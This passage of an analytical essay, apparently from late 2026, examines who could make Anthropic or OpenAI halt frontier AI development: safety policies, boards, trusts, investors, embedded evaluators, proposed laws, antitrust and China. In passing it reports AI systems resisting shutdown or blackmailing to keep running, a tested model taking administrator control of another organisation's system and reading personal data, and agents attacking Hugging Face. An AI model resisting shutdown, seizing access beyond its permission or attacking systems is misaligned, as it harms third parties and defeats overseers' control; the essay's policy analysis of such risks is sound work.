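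Even the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By October 2024 this exception also covered ordinary competitors. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic replaced it with goals that it publishes and grades itself on, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

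OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend partly on what other companies do:

| Framework | When rivals' behaviour matters | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards | Admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival |
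| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar precautions | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | Nothing specific before continuing |

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face incident, so its clause may have changed.

The main argument for these clauses is that a company that stops alone may just give the lead to someone less careful. In a June paper quoted in InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*, Anthropic warned that such a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe". The newsletter Memorandum adds that a company that stops investing in computing power loses customers and talent, and eventually the ability to do safety research. Another argument is honesty, since rivals and governments are better off knowing in advance if a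 company would abandon a strict promise under pressure.

The argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already use a rival's model to write malicious software, a second model that can do the same adds fairly little danger. But a second model that might escape adds its own chance of a disaster. A clause written with misuse in mind could therefore excuse a company for taking a risk that is no smaller just because a rival has already taken it.

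The clauses can also trigger one another. As with the unilateralist's curse, the more rivals a company has, the more likely at least one of them is to release a dangerous system without proper safeguards. The company may then relax its own rules, which gives the remaining rivals a reason to relax theirs. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits this loosening but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI would also have to know what safeguards the rival has, and it complained in November that it increasingly lacks this information.

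Anthropic's condition about having a significant lead has a different weakness. Companies a few months apart keep overtaking one another, and each can usually find some ranking in which it is behind. Google was back at the top in November, so version 3.0 probably did not require Anthropic to put off its next pre-training run that month, but Amodei chose to do so anyway. According to Tech Trenches, he also says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and lost much of a lead of several months as a result. Both decisions suggest that a leader can hold back under a weak rule if he wants to. A strict rule matters more when he doesn't want to, and Anthropic gave up its strictest one just before the year in which it might have needed it.

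Even a strict rule protects people only if the company can't easily rewrite it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but had not published the full definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later replied that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, though these lacked the tests for early warning signs it had originally promised. Updating a technical standard can be reasonable, but the executives who must obey the rule also decide when it is out of date.

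### The OpenAI board in 2023

When a chief executive ignores the company's rules, the directors have to act. OpenAI's directors tried something similar on November 17, 2023, when they dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Under a structure Altman had helped design, they had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. But Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that many of those employees held valuable shares. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

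Later testimony suggests that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, though some people guessed at the time that they had seen a frightening new model. Sutskever, one of those directors, testified in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair had also found a breakdown in trust, and concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause.

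The episode is still relevant to losing control. Helen Toner, another of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Directors don't watch models themselves, so if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them, they can't judge whether he should stop. Altman's side disputes that he misled anyone, and the law firm's findings give some support to a milder reading.

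Sutskever also said that when OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner answered that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. She had a good legal case, but closing OpenAI would not have stopped its work, because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs and had plenty of computing power. A board that wants to halt a dangerous project needs either the staff's agreement or a way to stop them from continuing it elsewhere.

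### Who could overrule Altman or Amodei now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions and stop a model's release. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the foundation's directors could end up checking decisions they had just approved as directors of the business.

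Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. That is still true after the listing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts through the board, by electing and removing directors.

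Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes how the board's seven seats are filled. The trust elects three directors. Shareholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal, and Anthropic expects the founders to control the committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

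This gives the following powers:

| Who | If the chief executive refuses to halt | If he halts and investors object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Stop a release, or replace the directors, who can dismiss him | Keep directors who support him |
| Anthropic's trust | Replace three directors, then find a fourth vote to dismiss him | Keep its three directors in place |
| Anthropic's founders | Protect him, or join the trust against him | Outvote the other shareholders |
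| Anthropic's public shareholders | Sell their shares or sue | Sell their shares or sue |

Anthropic's structure therefore does much more to protect Amodei if he wants to stop than to protect the public if he wants to continue. The trust can't dismiss him if the founders' three directors and the seventh director all support him. His fellow founders may be a more effective check, since a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast their 50.1% of the vote. If both Amodeis wanted to continue, four of the other five founders could outvote them. But the founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, so an open split would be surprising.

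The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's analysis of the company's prospectus. He expects the trust to gain control only after enough founders have left, and he thinks its members look suited to good corporate governance but not specifically to AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a harsher criticism, that the trust and board are weak and that Anthropic has no clear procedure for deciding to stop. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members are Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and comes from an industry with long experience of withholding products until they pass tests.

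Both companies' boards may be too slow to respond to some dangers. In July, OpenAI's agents went from leaving each other messages to attacking Hugging Face within days. Replacing directors would take longer, even if the trustees or the foundation learned of the danger immediately. Boards are better suited to decisions that take weeks, such as whether to start the next pre-training run.

### What directors owe, and to whom

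Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the companies materially affect and the public benefit named in their charters. Anthropic's charter, in the recent versions Willison (2026) found, commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". A director could cite those words to argue either for a halt or for staying ahead of China.

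The law lets directors of a public benefit corporation give more weight to the harm a profitable decision would do than directors of an ordinary company can. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by Boston 25 News, compares this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter was an ordinary company, so even directors who thought Musk would run it badly could hardly refuse a price so far above what their advisers thought it was worth.

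However, the law doesn't force directors to be careful. Under Delaware's statute, they owe no duty to members of the public just because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need shares worth $2 million, or 2% of the total if that is less. At Anthropic's expected value of $1.5 trillion, $2 million buys about one part in 750,000 of the company. A fairly small fund could therefore sue directors for being too cautious or too reckless. Someone whose hospital was shut down by an escaped AI agent could not use this rule, though they could still sue for damages under ordinary law. Courts usually defer to directors who have informed themselves and have no personal conflict of interest, so either kind of shareholder lawsuit would be hard to win.

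### Investors and the price of waiting

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The company disclosed the pre-training delay and warned that pausing training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also told investors that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

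These warnings are weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's leaders are. Lawyers list risks broadly in a prospectus because investors can sue over those a company concealed. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions models that resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. But the warnings could make it easier for Amodei to order a halt later, because investors who lost money on it would find it harder to claim they hadn't been told it might happen.

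By Mowshowitz's reading, however, Anthropic tells investors that its core strategy is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. It plans to let in embedded evaluators, but otherwise to slow down only if the whole industry does. Five weeks later, Amodei called for a law to limit recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent, since a law would slow his rivals too. But until Congress passes one, the plan Anthropic has given investors is to pursue the recursive self-improvement he fears.

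Anthropic could afford a delay much longer than six weeks, despite its long contracts for computing power. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, put these contracts at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it payable whatever happens; other counts are higher. Spread evenly, $450 billion comes to between $5 billion and $7 billion for every six weeks. Anthropic would not waste all of that during a delay, because it could use the computers to serve customers or do safety research. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay for two or three years of these contracts without any revenue. Losing its place in the race would do Anthropic more harm than the money wasted during a delay.

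The founders also have a personal financial stake. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each sold about 3.4 million shares at the listing and kept roughly 240 million. A halt that lowered the share price could therefore cost each of them billions of dollars on paper. Most of that loss would fall on the causes they support, since they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but a founder who wants to fund those causes may still find it painful.

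The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no say in running Anthropic and must trust the founders to do the right thing. This is reassuring for someone who worries that investors will force a careful company to hurry, but it also removes a check on the founders.

Customers may affect decisions faster than shareholders do, and a founder's voting control can't stop them from buying another model. In September, before the listing, Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers complained that the models refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Those safeguards mostly concern misuse, and some of the refusals were probably unnecessary.

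Going public forces a company to disclose more. Anthropic's prospectus described tests in which four models had reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, made itself an administrator of another organisation's system, changed its settings and read someone's personal data. NDTV describes these failures as previously undisclosed. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out more such information, and he thinks that could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure.

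### What staff can do

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could defeat their board, but they have not used that power to stop a model. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, supporting $35 billion of revenue over the previous year, so its leaders would have to listen if a few hundred researchers refused to work on a training run. But the employees also own shares, and many presumably believe they do more good by staying.

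In the summer's "Pacing the Frontier" letter, employees of AI companies asked Washington to act and made no such threat, so an executive could agree with all of it and change nothing. According to Axios, Altman said that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter is therefore poor evidence that employees pushed him into anything, though it probably made it easier for him to say in public what some of his researchers already believed.

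Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 attracted far more attention. Coxon, 27, had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety. He told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. One of his posts drew more than 172 million views, The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days later. Cyprus Mail credits Coxon's posts with upending the industry.

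The timing suggests that Coxon had some effect, but the main decisions were already under way. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training in August. METR's evaluators had been working inside the company since August 12, almost four weeks before Coxon left, so his resignation can't be why they first came in. In the essay, Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face incident. Coxon may have led him to publish sooner, use stronger terms, or commit publicly to something Anthropic was already trying, but we can't tell which from the essay alone.

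Joe Benton also left Anthropic, but other worried researchers have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, still leads alignment science at Anthropic. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week. Whether researchers resign doesn't depend only on how large they think the risk is. It may also depend on whether they think their work reduces it.

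Resigning also has a drawback for safety. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and Leike joined Anthropic. His departure may have embarrassed OpenAI into doing more, and it gave Anthropic a good researcher. But it also left OpenAI, which he thought was being careless, without one of the most senior people who might have objected to a dangerous training run.

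### What embedded evaluators have been able to do

Embedded evaluators can examine a company from the inside without depending on it for a career. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident and eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders could not have worked this out from released models alone, and it bears directly on Amodei's fear that capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them.

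Readers have to take much of it on trust, though. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Tech Trenches, and METR had great difficulty interpreting what employees told it. Some redactions are unavoidable because the evidence could help a rival speed up its research. An evaluator who can see the evidence but not publish it is still useful if people trust the evaluator's judgement.

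Amodei describes the evaluators' access as employee-like. He says their work is to assess, verify and report, which does not include ordering a halt. OpenAI's on-call staff have more direct power over a model because they can pause a run themselves. An evaluator who saw something alarming would have to persuade the company's managers, or warn the public if the terms of access allowed it. Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily, so it could also ask them to leave unless a law or binding contract prevented it.

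Anthropic could give evaluators more influence, without letting them run the company, by having them report to the trust and the board's safety committee as well as to management. The trustees would then no longer have to rely on Amodei's account of whether his models were under control. OpenAI's directors had no such independent source in 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman because they did not trust him and could not convince his staff that they were right.

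## Governments, China and the call to be regulated

Anthropic can let evaluators into its own offices, but it can't make Google or Meta do the same. Amodei and Altman therefore want limits that would also apply to their rivals. Asking for such limits makes sense for a chief executive who fears losing control and expects his rivals to carry on if he stops, though it can look insincere because he is already free to slow down.

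### How a binding rule changes the choice

The leader in the earlier worked example who puts the danger of his own system at 10% values going on at −0.1, everyone stopping at 0.9, and stopping while a rival goes on at −1.6. So he races if he expects the rival to continue, although he would much prefer a law that stopped them both.

Even an imperfect law can get this leader to stop, because he will stop once he thinks the chance that at least one rival will continue is below 40%. If he has four rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of continuing, the chance that at least one does is 59%, so he continues too. If a law cuts each rival's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one continues falls to 19%, and he stops.

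A leader who isn't worried, and puts his own danger at only 0.5%, would break an agreement that had no penalties, because going on is worth 0.945 to him even when everyone else has stopped, while stopping is worth 0.9. A penalty of 0.05, or a twentieth of the value of winning, would change his mind if inspectors were sure to catch him. If they would catch him only one time in ten, the penalty would have to be about ten times as large. Worried leaders might therefore keep a purely voluntary agreement with one another, but they need inspections and penalties once the group includes someone like this.

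Vice President JD Vance has answered the companies by saying they can simply stop. They can, and OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some of their work. But if the leader in the example stopped while a rival continued, he would go from −0.1 to −1.6, because he thinks the rival's system is more dangerous than his own. Vance's point is stronger if several companies will build such systems and any one of them can cause the disaster. In that version of the example, the leader should stop whatever his rivals do, and the lack of a law doesn't justify continuing.

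### Amodei's plan becomes an outline for a law

In September, Amodei proposed three steps, without insisting on their order. In the first, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether companies kept any later promise to slow down. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made this difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

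His essay of November 30 turns the second step into an outline for an American law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they release a frontier model, start training one or start using one internally. They disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations with a government licence, test and audit the models. Following a defined procedure, the authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use that puts the public at unacceptable risk.
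3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. After developing a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency can extend the wait.
5. If a model reaches a certain level of capability without safety and security to match, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

Some of this was already in the framework Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that framework would have made companies report serious security incidents within 15 days, hire at least one independent evaluator and pay penalties for false statements. It would also have let the authorities block risky models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for dangers including loss of control and automated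 research, which went further than Trump's executive order on AI.

The waiting period goes beyond testing because it slows research even when nobody has found anything wrong with a model. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. OpenAI wants limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor the models.

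OpenAI thinks perplexity is the most promising basis for these thresholds, alongside other tests. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N].

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as choosing at random among four possibilities. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 45% or more.

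Pachocki proposed the measure on November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, so people could use perplexity as a warning about a model before anyone has written a test for what it can do. The measure would also work no matter how much of the research AI was doing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* reports that he thinks AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. He wants developers to stay below a common limit until they reach a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

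He also admits several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Companies test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses abilities that come from later training, including step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Progress will look slower as models approach it, but each small gain will bring a larger leap in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

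Perplexity fails to capture some abilities, which is a serious problem for a safety limit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit based only on perplexity, set just beyond GPT-4's score, would have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would also miss much of what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI halted twice in 2026.

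Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because the company calculated them on its own internal code. An inspector could partly solve this by running every company's model on the same unpublished text and scoring it per character instead of per token, but companies would have to give the inspector access to their unreleased models.

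### Who decides, who checks and what happens to a company that refuses

Both proposals came two months after a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

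| | Amodei's law | Altman and Brockman's limits | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress and an agency | AI companies, by agreement | Companies, under voluntary commitments |
| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified | Outside auditors and board committees |
| What happens to a company that refuses | The authorities can block its training or release | Not specified | No legal penalty |

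Amodei welcomed the Accord, but he argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Altman hopes that companies will discuss perplexity as part of the safety standards they promised in the Accord. His proposal could start sooner than Amodei's because it doesn't have to wait for Congress, but it would be much weaker against a company that didn't want to take part.

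Altman and Brockman also say that "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how society would do so. If the companies negotiate the limits among themselves, the public has no obvious part in the decision.

OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June, so it does not oppose all legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had specified how federal law would override state rules (preemption) in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurements or the assessing bodies. The November proposal leaves much the same gaps. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. Companies would also remain liable for damage caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules.

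Amodei's plan also has a gap, because officials would have to judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports giving the government the power to block models, but he thinks disputes over those judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety argument. But companies keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a better measure than computing power alone. A law could use both, since each would detect some progress that the other missed.

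### When slowing down together may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that restrain trade. A company can slow down on its own, but *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint promise to do so could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

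An agreement between AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he suggests that the companies should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects them.

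Common standards can also make companies less careful. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a safety standard would have to remain free to exceed it.

Federal officials have cleared up some of this since September. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room to cooperate on safety and has offered to meet any company with a concern. He cited a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Under that approach, OpenAI could probably warn Google about a flaw that its agents had exploited. The statement does not settle whether the two companies could agree on how fast to develop models or when to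 release them, which pacing requires.

The companies have little other guidance. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a post in the newsletter aicentral, explains that the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Trump administration asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 but had not issued any by July. In the autumn, the Justice Department was reportedly considering an update. Companies can already ask the department to review a particular plan in advance. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a safety slowdown needed special protection.

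Even friendly guidance would not protect the companies from private lawsuits. By September 21 someone had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google, claiming they had illegally agreed to slow down at their paying subscribers' expense, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The chief executives' public statements that month are weak evidence of such an agreement, since Altman and Musk praised Amodei's essay without setting any pace. But a company's lawyers could still advise it to say less.

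The companies disagree about how much legal help they need. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But the limits that Pachocki, Altman and Brockman proposed in November go well beyond talking. If rivals promise one another not to build models above a certain level, they are making an agreement about their products, and the law is least clear about such agreements.

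A law would mostly remove this problem. Companies are not colluding if they slow down because Congress ordered them to, and American courts generally allow rivals to lobby together for such a law.

### The charge that the leaders are protecting themselves

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He called the combination "moat-digging", because it could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. Critics of big business have made similar accusations. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,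 Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse".

Smaller companies have an interest in this argument too. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

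Amodei's outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not have to follow it. Le Pogam replies that rules only large companies can afford will keep others from joining them. Testing costs are probably a minor obstacle, because a newcomer that can pay to train a frontier model can also pay for lawyers and auditors. A slow or biased agency would be a bigger obstacle, because it could delay a newcomer's first model for months while established companies kept selling theirs.

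The waiting period also seems an unlikely way for a market leader to protect itself, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. It would delay the leading company first and give those behind time to catch up. But Google was back in the lead by November, so Amodei could want such a rule for commercial reasons as well as out of fear.

A rule can help Anthropic and still make the public safer, so the rule's content is a better guide than guesses about motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Nobody could then stop the companies from setting a pace that suited their profits. Under a law like Amodei's, an agency would have the final say, and Anthropic would have to obey it too. People who fear a cartel therefore have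 more reason to oppose the exemption than the law.

### Washington's incentives

Trump has played down the warnings. In September he said the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI, and he has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He also argues that strict rules could let China catch up.

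A slowdown would also be politically damaging. Martin cites a forecast that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American economic output next year, and AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's September essay. Voters would notice the lost investment immediately but would never see an accident that the slowdown had prevented. The Accord avoids this problem because the president can say he has acted, and no company has to slow down.

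Supporters of regulation have better prospects in Congress than they did in October. Democrats won the November elections and take over in January, and Amodei published his outline less than a month after the vote. Some members want to go further than he does. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. Their aim is close to Altman and Brockman's stated aim of keeping people in control, but OpenAI's limit would rise over time.

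Trump could still veto a bill passed by a new majority, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. So until his term ends in January 2029, a law that slows AI probably needs either his consent or many Republican votes. Waiting until then may be too late if Amodei and Pachocki are right about how fast AI is advancing. This makes Amodei's position on the states more important, because a state could act sooner if Congress left it free to do so.

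### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

People who oppose a slowdown because of China assume that China would keep going, that America's lead is too short to give any of it up, and that falling behind China would be worse than the added risk of losing control. Amodei accepts the first assumption for now and shares some of the fear behind the third, but he disputes the second because he thinks the United States can lengthen its lead.

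He wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and secret methods, and tighter measures against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful.

However, the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei hopes for would use up the whole six-to-twelve-month lead and more, unless the export controls worked very well or China slowed down too. Some of the lead might survive if Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, because they would then have less to copy when the Americans slowed down. But the better Amodei's measures against distillation worked, the less this would help.

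Lifland and his colleagues estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement of its next pre-training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model, and the figures for the longer wait assume that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model.

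If the estimates are roughly right, the law would use up between a sixth and a third of America's lead by the time AI research was fully automated, and between 29% and 83% by the later point. The United States could therefore adopt Amodei's waiting period without help from China and still be ahead, but perhaps could not wait much longer than that.

Lifland doubts that this would be enough. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, because he doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. No American lead is that long, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard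 to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing.

The two men disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Export controls and a modest slowdown might be enough if it takes two years, but not if it takes ten. Nobody knows how long it will take, which is a reason to begin negotiating now, since a treaty would take time to agree and verify. Pausing before a treaty is agreed is riskier, because if the talks failed after three months, the United States would have given up between a quarter and a half of its lead.

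Rendall and his co-authors think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American rush could provoke it into doing so. If they are right, Trump is helping to create the race he wants to win. But Chinese companies are building strong models, and their government could change its mind. The export controls Amodei supports could make China more or less likely to race. They give the United States something to offer in a negotiation, but Chinese leaders may see them as proof that the United States wants to dominate China.

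The two governments have at least started talking about AI. On September 25, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Amodei applauded the channel. It doesn't limit what either country trains, but it could be very useful if an escaped agent attacked Chinese systems and China's government had to decide whether the U.S. government was behind it.

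Governments may also be more willing than companies to take risks, if Rendall and his co-authors are right that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. An agency run by such officials could have the power to block a training run and never use it. The waiting period is less vulnerable to this because it would apply automatically, whereas someone has to decide to block a model.

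## How to tell whether a belief moved a decision

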